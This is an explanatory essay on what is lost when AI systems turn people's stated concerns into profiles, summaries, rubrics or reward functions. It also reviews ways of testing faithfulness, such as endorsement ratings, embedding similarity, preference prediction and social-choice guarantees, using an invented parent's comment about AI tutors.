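# What Is Lost When AI Systems Restate Human Values as Objectives

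## What does it mean to restate a value as something a machine can optimize?

People usually say what they care about in ordinary sentences, whether in a reply to a public consultation, a survey comment, or a chat with an assistant. Software that has to act on such a sentence often converts it into another form first. An AI assistant may keep a note of its user's preferences. A city may use a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to summarize thousands of letters in two pages. Companies that build language models write lists of principles and scoring criteria, and train the models to meet them.

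A *stated concern* is what a person said or wrote about what matters to them. A *restatement* is any new version of it that an AI system produces, from a light paraphrase to a formula. An *optimizable form* is a restatement precise enough that a system can use it to compare options and pick the one that scores best. Optimizing means doing this repeatedly or across a great many options. A restatement is *faithful* if it leads to the judgments the person would make about the cases the concern was about, though checking this is a separate and hard problem.

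### One comment in five forms

Take an invented example. A school district asks parents about AI tutors, programs that explain schoolwork to a pupil in conversation, and one father writes:

> I want AI tutors in my daughter's school only if a teacher reads what they tell her.

The versions of it below are inventions too.

A *value profile* is a short description in words of what one person values, which a system uses to predict that person's judgments. The father's might contain the entry "Open to AI in education; values human oversight." Both halves are more or less true of him, but the entry leaves out the teacher, the reading, his daughter and the "only if". If the district were considering a plan in which a contractor audits the tutors once a year, a system working from that entry would probably predict that he approves.

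A summary such as "Parents broadly welcomed AI tutors, and many asked for safeguards" covers many people at once. The father counts toward both clauses, and so may a mother who wrote that she likes the tutors but that no teacher should read her son's chats, because they are private. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell that her safeguard is the opposite of his.

The next step is a rule, an instruction about what to do or not to do, such as "AI tutors must operate under adult supervision." AI developers collect such rules into a *constitution*, a written list of principles they use to train or steer a model. The rules need some rewording for this purpose, and *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical sequence. The general rule "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data" becomes "The assistant should not disclose any personal information" for human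 readers, and then "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information" for the model that will judge between answers.

The restated rule covers any personal information, not just user data, so read literally it includes a film star's birthday. It also turns a prohibition into a way of choosing between two responses, so the judging model has to pick one even if both disclose something. The father's comment would change in the same way. "Choose the response that keeps a teacher informed" can separate better tutor replies from worse ones, but it doesn't allow the answer "in that case, no tutor."

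A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a model's answers. Say the district asks a model to draft plans for the tutoring service and scores each draft out of 20. One line of the rubric is "Provides for teacher review of tutor conversations: 2 points." A draft with no teacher review can still score 18, so meeting his condition earns extra points but is no longer required.

The last form is a *reward function*, a formula that gives each outcome a number, which a system then tries to make as large as possible. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, use the example of robots that should "collaborate efficiently", which an engineer might write as a weighted sum: one weight times task completion, plus another times a penalty for collisions, and so on. A formula of the same shape for the tutors could be

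$$R = 0.8\,L + 0.2\,T$$

where *L* is how much pupils learn from the tutors, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *T* is the share of the school's pupils whose tutor messages a teacher has opened. This is a *proxy objective*: it stands in for what people want and captures only part of it. (A teacher can open a message without reading it, for a start.) Now give the system three options. Assume that pupils learn less under the supervised plan, because teachers have time to read only so many conversations.

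| Option | *L* | *T* | *R* | Father's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, and a teacher reads everything | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | first |
| No tutors | 0 | 0 | 0 | second |
| Tutors, and nobody reads anything | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | last |

The father's last choice gets the highest score. Raising the weight on *T* only partly fixes this. With both weights at 0.5, the scores become 0.80, 0 and 0.45, and the supervised plan wins. But unread tutors still beat no tutors, whatever the weight on *T*, because *T* is zero in both cases. If the teachers turn out to have no time to read anything, the system will install the unread tutors he ruled out.

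The problem is therefore the form of the formula more than its weights. It works if *R* equals *L* when a teacher opens every pupil's messages, 0 when there are no tutors, and −1 when tutors run and some messages go unopened. The three options then score 0.6, 0 and −1, which matches his ranking. So a formula can express his condition, though a weighted sum of these two terms can't. The new formula still measures whether messages are opened rather than whether they are read, and hard optimization can turn a gap like that into real damage.

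### Seven kinds of change

These versions differ from the comment in ways worth telling apart.

| Kind of change | What happens | In the tutor example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A point disappears | The profile has no teacher in it |
| Merging with other people's points | One person's point dissolves into a broader one | "Safeguards" covers both his teacher and the mother's privacy |
| Loss of conditions | An "only if", "unless" or "until" drops out | "Open to AI in education" |
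| Loss of weight or priority | The point survives but counts for too little | 2 points out of 20 |
| Loss of reasons | The grounds for the concern drop out | Had he added that an app once taught her fractions wrongly for a month, the rule could still have come out the same |
| Loss of disagreement | A split between people vanishes | "Parents broadly welcomed AI tutors" |
| Addition or reversal | The restatement contains something the person did not say, or would reject | "AI in education" is wider than tutors; the first formula ranks unread tutors above none |

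This is a working classification, not an established theory, and the kinds overlap. Losing a condition is strictly an omission, but it has its own row because it can leave a statement the speaker would deny. Without the mention of his daughter, the father's comment is vaguer but still true of him, whereas without everything after "school" it becomes "I want AI tutors in my daughter's school", which he would deny. Loss of priority can happen even when every word of the original is kept.

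Not every change is a fault. A district can't write a rule for one child, so its rules have to leave his daughter out, and he presumably wouldn't mind. Whether a change matters depends a lot on which options come up later. For example, the profile entry does no harm until somebody proposes the contractor.

### What the sentence means and what the father meant

Keeping every word of the comment would not settle things either, because he meant more than the words themselves mean. Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) separates the standard meaning of a sign from what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion, and notes that the two may well differ. On Grice's account, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to have some effect on an audience, such as getting them to believe something, and intends it to work by way of their recognizing that intention. Understanding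 what the commenter meant therefore requires knowing what effect he intended the comment to have.

Grice (1975) argues in *Logic and Conversation* that hearers can work out what a speaker implies because they assume he is cooperating. They expect him to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, and to mention only what is relevant. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has *said* only that the friend has not been to prison, but he has *implied* something else, perhaps that the friend is the type to give in to temptation, or that the colleagues are crooks. Grice calls what is implied an implicature.

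A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives Grice's example of a companion telling someone who is low on petrol that there is a station around the corner. The remark implies that the station is open, but the companion can add that he doesn't know whether it is.

We can test the tutor comment this way. The father would contradict himself if he added "but bring them in even if no teacher reads a word," so the ban on unsupervised tutors is part of what his sentence means. But he could add "and I'm not sure I want them even then" without contradiction. His welcome for *supervised* tutors is therefore an implicature, which he never stated but nearly every reader would infer. The order of preference in the table of options depends on it.

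He also left the purpose of the reading unstated. Presumably a teacher who spots a wrong explanation will correct it. He left that out because any cooperative reader would know it. A system that only records each opened transcript can satisfy his sentence and still miss what he meant. A system that restates what he said must either leave these implicatures out and lose part of what he meant, or write them in and attribute to him things he is still free to take back.

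His reasons are a harder case. Grice held that only a speaker's primary intention bears on what he means. If I tell a man something to get him to act, the action I hope for is not part of what I meant. By the same logic, the worry behind the father's comment may be part of neither what the sentence means nor what he meant by it. Yet his judgment of a new case can depend on that worry. Suppose the school offers to have a second AI read all the transcripts and pass the worrying ones to a teacher. He might well agree if he is afraid of wrong answers, but he won't if he wants an adult who knows his daughter to follow her conversations. Even a charitable reading of his comment doesn't show which reason he has. Being faithful to him, in the sense of reaching the judgments he would reach, can therefore take more than understanding what he meant.

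### Putting different things on one scale

Unlike the profile and the summary, the rubric and the reward function place learning and a teacher's reading on a single scale, so that enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Sociologists call this *commensuration*. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines it as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". Prices and cost-benefit analyses are other examples. Espeland and Stevens analyze commensuration as a form of power as well as a technique, and discuss what is at stake when somebody calls a thing incommensurable, that is, refuses to put it on the common scale. The father's "only if" looks like a small refusal of that sort, because it lets no gain in learning make up for the loss of the teacher's reading.

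A common scale also depends on classification. In *What's New with Numbers?*, a review of research on quantification, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) point out that people have to agree on what they are measuring before they can measure it. Before *T* can have a value, someone has to decide whether skimming counts as reading and whether a classroom assistant counts as a teacher. A reader who sees only that *T* equals 1 can't recover those decisions. Mennicken and Espeland add that once people combine such figures into indices and rankings, the results circulate far from where they were produced.

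In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), an interview about the *U.S. News* rankings of American law schools, Wendy Espeland recalls that the magazine applied one algorithm to every school, although the schools had different missions and some existed mainly to train people for public service. Michael Sauder describes deans who knew their schools' particular strengths and were frustrated to see them "reduced to a single number". The deans didn't believe the number but had to manage by it because applicants did.

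Numbers still have advantages. They help administrators with questions that Mennicken and Espeland put as how many, how valuable, and what to expect, all of which a district with a fixed budget has to answer. A parent can also find a weight of 0.2 and object to it. Su and colleagues think that people can review objectives in plain language far more easily than a set of weights, and for most parents that is surely right. But "values human oversight" is easy to approve precisely because it leaves open what happens when learning and oversight conflict, a question the formula settles, even if wrongly.

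### Why restate at all?

If so much can be lost, the district might do better to give the system the comments as they stand. Su and colleagues propose something similar. They call the translation of human intent into numerical rewards "inherently lossy" and want developers to give objectives to groups of cooperating machines in natural language. But their proposal mostly shifts the translation to a later step. On one of the two routes they describe, a language model reads the plain-language objective and writes the reward function. They also concede that the language is ambiguous. "Agents should cooperate" might mean that the agents share resources, keep out of each other's way, or actively help each other, and different models may write quite different functions from the same words.

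A system that picks among the three tutoring options needs a standard for choosing, whether a developer wrote it down or the model applies it without anyone having spelled it out. The need is even clearer in training by trial and error, which can't work without some signal of which trials went better. The district also needs a standard when comments conflict. The father wants a teacher to read the chats, and the mother wants no teacher to read them. If their children share a class and the class has one policy, neither comment contains a way to decide between them.

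Comments also get restated because there are too many to read. At a minute each, 30,000 comments take 500 hours, or twelve and a half forty-hour weeks. A language model can read them much faster, but the school board members who answer for the decision can't, so they get a restatement. They could instead read 200 randomly chosen comments in full, which avoids any rewording but leaves out the other 29,800.

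The case for restating a value is much weaker when there is only one person and one assistant. A current language model can keep a seventeen-word sentence in its instructions and reread it at every decision. It still has to interpret the sentence, but it interprets it anew each time from the full wording, including the "only if". A district can do part of this too by storing each comment next to the rule or score derived from it. Then, when someone proposes using the second AI as a reader, a person can look up what the father wrote and, better, phone him and ask.

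## How can anyone tell whether a restatement is faithful?

The direct test would be to ask the person to judge a range of cases and count how often their judgments match what the restatement implies. This is seldom practical because the person is usually no longer available, the cases that matter may not have come up yet, and a consultation can involve thousands of people. Researchers therefore use four broad kinds of substitute. They ask people whether a text represents them, measure how similar two texts are, try to predict people's choices from the restatement, or prove that a method of writing summaries represents every large enough group fairly.

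Three more restatements of the father's comment help tell these apart. He wrote, "I want AI tutors in my daughter's school only if a teacher reads what they tell her."

- Vague: "I want AI used responsibly in my daughter's school."
- Reversed: "I want AI tutors in my daughter's school only if no teacher reads what they tell her."
- Exact: "Let my girl's school have tutoring bots provided some teacher goes through their messages to her, not otherwise."

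A good measure ought to put the exact one first and the reversed one last.

### Asking people whether a text represents them

*Endorsement* is a person's own report that a restatement matches what they meant. It is very useful because the person can draw on things they never wrote down, such as why the father wants a teacher involved at all.

The wording of the question matters a good deal. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, asked US residents how well a short text captured their viewpoint on abortion. People chose among seven answers from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6), with "well" in the middle. The researchers deliberately weighted the scale toward positive answers so that people could distinguish a text they broadly agreed with from one that matched their view in detail. They also asked people to explain their ratings, including what someone could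 add to the text or make more concrete.

That last request is useful because people readily agree with restatements of their views. The father would agree with the vague restatement, since he does want AI used responsibly. On a five-point scale he might give it a 4, only slightly lower than a 5 for the exact one. He would reject the reversed one if he noticed the "no", but people often miss changes to their own answers.

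*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected many endorsements in a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping and tariffs, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on representativeness (how far it reflected their perspective), informativeness, neutrality, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

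The models had not summarized the raters' own opinions, so a low rating can mean either that the summary was bad or that nobody whose opinion was summarized thought like the rater. The ratings test how well a summary fits the public, not whether it was faithful to a particular comment.

### When a model does the rating

Asking thousands of people about every draft is impractical, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well this works by giving models the same instructions, question and summaries as each human rater, along with that rater's opinion. It then measured the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

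Off-the-shelf models did not exceed a correlation of 0.4 with people on any dimension. In the 1-to-5 ratings, they did best on representativeness and policy approval, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35. Larger models did better than very small ones, so the models of late 2026 may well beat these results, but confirming that would require a new test.

The same project trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human-rated items and tested it on the other 900. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.48, averaged over the dimensions. The next-best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. DeliberationJudge also takes only 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the language models take more than 8.

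Still, a correlation of 0.48 is not high. On representativeness alone it is about 0.50, so the judge accounts for about a quarter (0.50 squared) of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise in the ratings themselves. Each item had only one rater, so we can't tell how closely even a perfect judge could have matched them.

A judge whose individual ratings are unreliable can still compare systems well, because its errors may average out. Across the five summarizing models, the judge's ranking matched the human ranking perfectly on informativeness (a rank correlation of 1.00) and closely on neutrality and policy approval (0.90 each). On representativeness, the dimension nearest to faithfulness, the correlation was only 0.60. With five models, swapping first and third place is enough to lower the correlation to 0.60, and a random ordering would score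 at least that high 17% of the time. This is weak support for the project's later use of these scores, including its finding that summaries serve minority opinions worse.

### Measuring similarity of meaning

The second family compares the texts themselves and needs no raters. It relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar patterns of use get similar lists. One can picture each text as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

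$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, but the scale differs from model to model. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that one popular series of models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had judged very dissimilar. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means little unless one knows what scores the same model gives other pairs.

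Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, uses embeddings to audit the official summaries of Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. Each person gets a *coverage* score:

$$c(i)=\max_{j}\cos(e_i,s_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of what person *i* wrote on the topic, and $s_j$ is the embedding of the *j*-th sentence of the summary. A person gets a high score if the embedding of just one summary sentence is close to theirs. Mahajan counts people as excluded when their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line however good the summary is, so we learn little from the audit's overall exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3%, and more from looking at which people fall below the line.

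Coverage also ignores proportions. Suppose half the commenters are enthusiasts, all at one point in the space, and the other half are sceptics, all at another. If a summary has five sentences at the enthusiasts' point and one at the sceptics', every commenter still has a perfect match, so everyone's coverage is 1.

The *Wasserstein distance* does register the imbalance. Imagine the commenters as a heap of earth, with an equal share for each person, and the sentences as six holes of equal size. The distance comes from the cheapest way to fill the holes:

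$$W_2^2=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert e_i-s_j\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of earth that goes from person *i* to sentence *j*. The one sceptical sentence has room for a sixth of the earth, but the sceptics make up half of it. The other third has to travel to the enthusiasts' sentences. If the two points are a distance of 1 apart, $W_2^2$ is 1/3 and the distance is about 0.58. (Mahajan first squeezes the embeddings down to 50 dimensions, which keeps only about 56% of the variation in them.)

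Mahajan also counts concepts. Software extracts key phrases from the comments and the summary, and reduces words to their stems so that "teacher" matches "teachers". *Concept recall* is the share of the commenters' phrases that appear in the summary, and *concept precision* is the share of the summary's phrases that appear in the comments. Recall will be low for any six-sentence summary of thousands of comments, so it is most useful for comparing summaries of the same length. The counts mislead in the father's case, because the reversed restatement keeps his key phrases and would score close to 100% on both measures, while the exact one, which uses "bots" and "messages", would score low.

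### Why a reversal can look like a match

One simple measure of similarity divides the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two together. Compared with the father's comment, the reversed restatement scores 0.89, the vague one 0.37 and the exact one 0.13, so the measure ranks them in the reverse order of faithfulness. Embeddings capture more than shared words, and a decent one will place "tutoring bots" near "AI tutors", but overlap in wording still affects them strongly.

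Frias (2026) explains in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that reversing an instruction usually takes a change of one or two words, while restating it faithfully in new words replaces nearly all of them. In Frias's test sentences, the reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the faithful rewrites had an overlap of about 0.06.

Frias audited a working system's check, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check passed all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also passed all 56 that changed the meaning. In one of those 56, an order to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an order to administer it, and the pair scored 0.9608.

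A different cutoff would not have fixed the score. Frias also measured how often it rated a faithful rewrite closer to the original than a broken one. Guessing would give 0.5. When the broken rewrite had lost a condition, such as the father's "only if", the result was 0.48 on one set of sentences and 0.47 on another. When "must" had become "should", the results were 0 and 0.125, so the score nearly always rated the weakened version closer to the original than the faithful one.

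Other tests point the same way:

- Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared sentences with "Global warming is real." A widely used model, all-mpnet-base-v2, gave "Global warming is a hoax" a cosine of 0.81, and a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real only 0.78.
- Cao took pairs of sentences that people had judged roughly similar and added a simple negation to the first of each pair. Across ten models, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 51.57% of cases.
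- In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a language model rewrote sentences to sound more certain or less certain. The median cosine between the old and new versions stayed close to 1.
- Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked models to find arguments on one side of a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved were on the other side.

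Embeddings are somewhat sensitive to direction, however. When Cao used pairs that people had judged very similar, the partner scored higher than the negation in 77.25% of cases. In Frias's second test, reversals and faithful rewrites shared equally many words with the original, and the two best models ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time. That test had only ten pairs of each type, so the figures are rough. Extra training also helps. Truong and colleagues lowered the "hoax" score to 0.39, and Sparacino and colleagues cut wrong-side results from 39.7% to 2%, although on another dataset their retrained model returned more than twice as many arguments on the wrong topic.

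This affects how far to trust coverage scores. Mahajan repeated the Canadian audit with two other embedding models, and the rankings of individuals correlated with the original ones at 0.665 to 0.857. But one was all-mpnet-base-v2, which has the "hoax" problem, and the other was nomic-embed-text, a version of which Frias found no better than chance at telling a reversed instruction from a faithful one. This agreement therefore doesn't show that any of the three models can detect which side a person is on. Cao and Frias tested only models that anyone can download, so the main model, which comes from OpenAI, may do better.

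Mahajan acknowledges that a low coverage score can mean either that a summary left a person out or that it fairly generalized what they said, as it might by turning "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". Mahajan therefore treats a low score as grounds for a closer look, not as proof of exclusion. The work on negation suggests that a high score can also mislead, because a summary sentence that contradicts a person on their exact topic can give them a high score.

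One remedy Mahajan suggests is measuring entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. This seems to suit the father's case, because the reversed restatement doesn't follow from what he wrote. But when Frias replaced the cosine with an off-the-shelf entailment model, it scored 0.83 on the first set of sentences and 0.53, close to guessing, on a set from a separate writing session.

### Predicting the person's choices

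The third approach asks whether a restatement forecasts a person's choices as well as their own words do. Of the four, it comes closest to the definition of faithfulness. Suppose the district puts ten yes-or-no proposals to the father, and a language model tries to predict his answers. With no information about him it gets 5 right. With his own comment it gets 9, and with the vague restatement 7. Then

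$$\text{share preserved}=\frac{7-5}{9-5}=50\%$$

Half of the usable signal has survived. Simply dividing 7 by 9 would give a flattering 78%, because the predictor gets five right for free. (Ten choices are too few for real use. Someone tossing a coin gets seven or more right 17% of the time.)

The published version of this measure uses information, not accuracy. In the method of Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, the predictor gives a probability to each possible answer. Its loss on a question is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the answer the person actually chose. The usable information in a description is the amount by which the description lowers the average loss, compared with no description:

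$$I(\text{description})=L(\text{nothing})-L(\text{description})$$

The share preserved is then *I* for the restatement divided by *I* for the original.

The two versions can differ a lot. Suppose the predictor assigns each answer a probability of 50% with no information, 70% with the vague restatement, and 90% with the father's comment or either of the other two restatements.

| Restatement | Right out of ten | Share by accuracy | Share by information |
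|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 7 | 50% | 22% |
| Reversed | 1 | −100% | −378% |
| Exact | 9 | 100% | 100% |

The vague restatement drops from 50% to 22% because the predictor is wrong more often and less sure when it is right. In sharp contrast to the cosine result, the reversed restatement does far worse than no information, because it makes the predictor confident of the wrong answers.

The table assumes a predictor that takes each restatement at face value, but Sorensen and colleagues train theirs on the kind of description it will receive. If a system reversed everybody's concerns, their predictor could learn to undo the reversal, and the measured share might stay at 100%. The published measure shows what a trained reader could recover from a text, which may be more than an official would understand from reading it.

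They also use a different point of comparison. They infer each profile from the person's earlier ratings and compare it with those ratings. Their best profiles preserve 70% or more of the usable information, but that figure is a share of what the ratings contained, not of anything the person said in their own words.

A text can also predict people's answers well without restating anything. On a dataset of American political opinions, demographic details predicted people's answers better than value profiles did, mostly because the details included political affiliation. Similarly, a note of how the father votes might predict some of his answers even though it contains nothing he wrote.

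Finally, the test has to include choices where the detail lost in the restatement would change the person's answer. If all ten proposals had a teacher reading everything, the entry "Open to AI in education" might predict his answers perfectly, even though it doesn't mention the teacher.

### Guaranteeing groups their share

In the fourth family, researchers set a standard for a list of statements about a whole group and look for a procedure that provably meets it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally deals with a fixed set of candidates. In Fish and colleagues' *generative social choice*, any statement someone could write is a candidate, and a language model helps search among them.

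Say 100 parents comment and the report has room for five statements, so that each statement should speak for 20 parents. The standard is *balanced justified representation*. It requires a way of assigning 20 parents to each statement that leaves no group of 20 or more with a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if there is some statement, on the list or not, that all of them would rate at a certain level or higher, while every one of them rates their assigned statement below that level. For *n* people and *k* statements, there must be no group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people, statement α and threshold θ such that

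$$u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

where $u_i$ is person *i*'s rating and $\omega(i)$ is the statement assigned to them.

A simple procedure achieves this. It finds the statement and the group of 20 parents for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It then adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 parents aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

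To see why it works, suppose a group did end up with a shared complaint, and consider the first member the procedure set aside. The whole group was still there at that point, so the procedure could have chosen the statement they all wanted. It chose one whose 20 parents were at least as satisfied, and this member was among them. So this member has no complaint, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof requires perfect knowledge of how every parent would rate every possible statement, and a perfect search for the best one. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for both. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on the seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. That looks better than the performance of the judges in DeliberationBank, though the two measures aren't directly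 comparable. GPT-4o also had more information about each person: their answers to several open questions, and their ratings of four other statements, with reasons.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out how the model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If its predicted ratings are off by at most β, and the search misjudges ratings by at most δ, a group can fall short by up to 2β + δ rating levels, and they prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller shortfall. With β = 1 and δ = 0, twenty parents who would rate a missing statement "exceptionally" (6) might all be left with one they rate "very well" (4). β is a cap on the worst error and 0.93 is only the average, so the real β must be larger than 1 unless GPT-4o's errors were remarkably even.

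They also account for length. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with two equally long statements gives everyone a statement they like but badly misleads the reader about the balance. Their version of the standard gives the majority view nine tenths of the space. In their experiments, they asked GPT-4o, not people, how satisfied each person would be, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would actually endorse the statements.

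In August 2024, Fish and colleagues turned 100 Americans' views on abortion into five statements, then asked a new sample of 100 people to rate how well the statements captured their own views. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" captured. This matching raises the score of any list of statements. Five statements that GPT-4o wrote in a single step, without the researchers' procedure, scored 78.

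The comparison of shared complaints is more telling. The largest group sharing a complaint had 5 members for the procedure's list and 9 for the single-step list, both below the 20 needed for a violation. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that either list is free of violations, because the researchers tested each list only against the statements on the other. For high-stakes uses, they recommend "trust, but verify", in which participants also vote on each other's statements and the organizers adopt the generated list only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

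The guarantee protects the father only if enough other parents agree with him. If 19 others would rate the exact restatement as highly as he does, all twenty can't end up with statements they rate lower. The guarantee also allows the vague restatement, as long as parents rate it as highly as anything more precise. The reversed restatement may even belong on the list, because if twenty parents agree with the mother who wants no teacher reading her son's chats, leaving their statement out could violate the guarantee.

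## How much do people leave out before an AI restates anything?

All these tests assume that the person has a settled view for a restatement to match. Often they do, and have just left the obvious parts unwritten, as the father did with the purpose of the reading. But he may never have decided whether a second AI could do the reading. An AI that fills in an answer loses some of his meaning if he had a different view, but if he had no view, it has supplied one for him.

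### What speakers expect a listener to work out

The harmless kind of omission is easy to see in instructions, because the speaker knows exactly what should happen. For *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks that involved moving objects, and asked them to write what they would tell another person to do. The 750 instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one step and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more.

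Each step has an action, an object and a destination. Instructions for one-step tasks mentioned 95% of these details, and instructions for the longest tasks mentioned 74%. The share of details that people named clearly enough for the listener to understand without looking around fell from 89% to 27%. People also went from mentioning each step separately to making about one separate mention for every five steps.

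People tended to list the moves when they had nothing in common, and they compressed most when a single rule covered everything, as in "put all the black objects in the bin." Anyone who can see the table can work out the individual moves from that instruction, so leaving them out wasn't careless, and it is what Grice would predict of a cooperative speaker.

The robots could not unpack it nearly as well. Xu and Wu tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on 120 simulated tasks. They didn't use the participants' own sentences here, but had a language model write instructions in the same styles. These are the results for the best of the three, π0.5, when the instruction still listed every step separately:

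| What the instruction gives | Success |
|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination by name | 38.0% |
| The same, but the robot must look to see which things are meant | 35.2% |
| The result, without the action | 33.5% |
| The action, without an object or destination | 26.9% |
| A purpose, without an action or result | 22.8% |

Success also fell when instructions didn't list the steps. On 50 longer tasks that a speaker could describe all at once, π0.5 succeeded about 23.5% of the time when the instruction spelled everything out, 13.1% with a phrase like "all the yellow objects", and 4.3% when the instruction gave only a purpose for the whole set. So people shorten their instructions most on the tasks where doing so most reduces the robot's success. Wording doesn't explain all the failures, though, because even with complete instructions, the robots did better when they received one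 step at a time. For one model, this raised success from 8.2% to 19.5%.

Here the outcome clearly differs from the instruction because the machine misunderstood what was meant, since the demonstration had already established the right answer. There is no such demonstration of what the father wants.

### Preferences that people form while answering

In many decisions, people may not have complete preferences to report. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments on *elicitation* (getting people to express preferences or values) and concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer. The main evidence is that two questions that ought to give the same ranking often give opposite ones.

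Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, report an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played with their own money. One pair of bets looked like this:

- Safer bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

On average the two are worth the same:

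$$\tfrac{11}{12}\cdot 12-\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot 24 \;=\; 9 \;=\; \tfrac{2}{12}\cdot 79-\tfrac{10}{12}\cdot 5$$

Players first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, under rules that made an honest price their best strategy. Across ten pairs of favorable bets, they chose the safer bet 229 times. In 185 of those cases (81%), they then put a higher price on the long shot they had turned down. The opposite switch was rare. Of the 255 times they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 25 times (10%).

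The explanation in Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, is that someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downward for everything else, whereas someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The casino players may also have asked high prices because they wanted to keep playing. But the pattern also appeared with bets that lost money on average, where players who wanted to keep playing would have had a reason to do the opposite.

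Random error doesn't seem to explain this either. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student faced a similar pair of bets three times. He chose the safer bet every time, yet he always priced it lower than the long shot. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

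According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this result with tighter controls, but found the reversals again. Later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which people have when they answer a public consultation.

In an example closer to public decisions, researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. 67% chose the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programs equally good. Their numbers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. A reward function built from the choices would weight lives heavily, while one built from the filled-in numbers would weight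 cost, and each would match the answers it was built from. Slovic treats rating scales as the same sort of task as filling in the number, so the problem is also relevant to public input like OpenAI's, which includes both rankings and ratings.

People still have values. Slovic's claim is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Many parents have never compared AI tutoring plans, but the father can be quite sure that he doesn't want his daughter left alone with an AI tutor.

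### The same kidney patients, again and again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how settled moral views are by repeatedly putting the same question to the same people. They asked which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a question that developers of medical software have wanted the public to help answer. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. In the larger of the two studies, which had 52 usable participants, six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in varying order.

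People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three disputed pairs. If a survey asked the same person about a disputed pair on two random occasions, the answers would differ roughly one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 people always gave the same answer on all six pairs.

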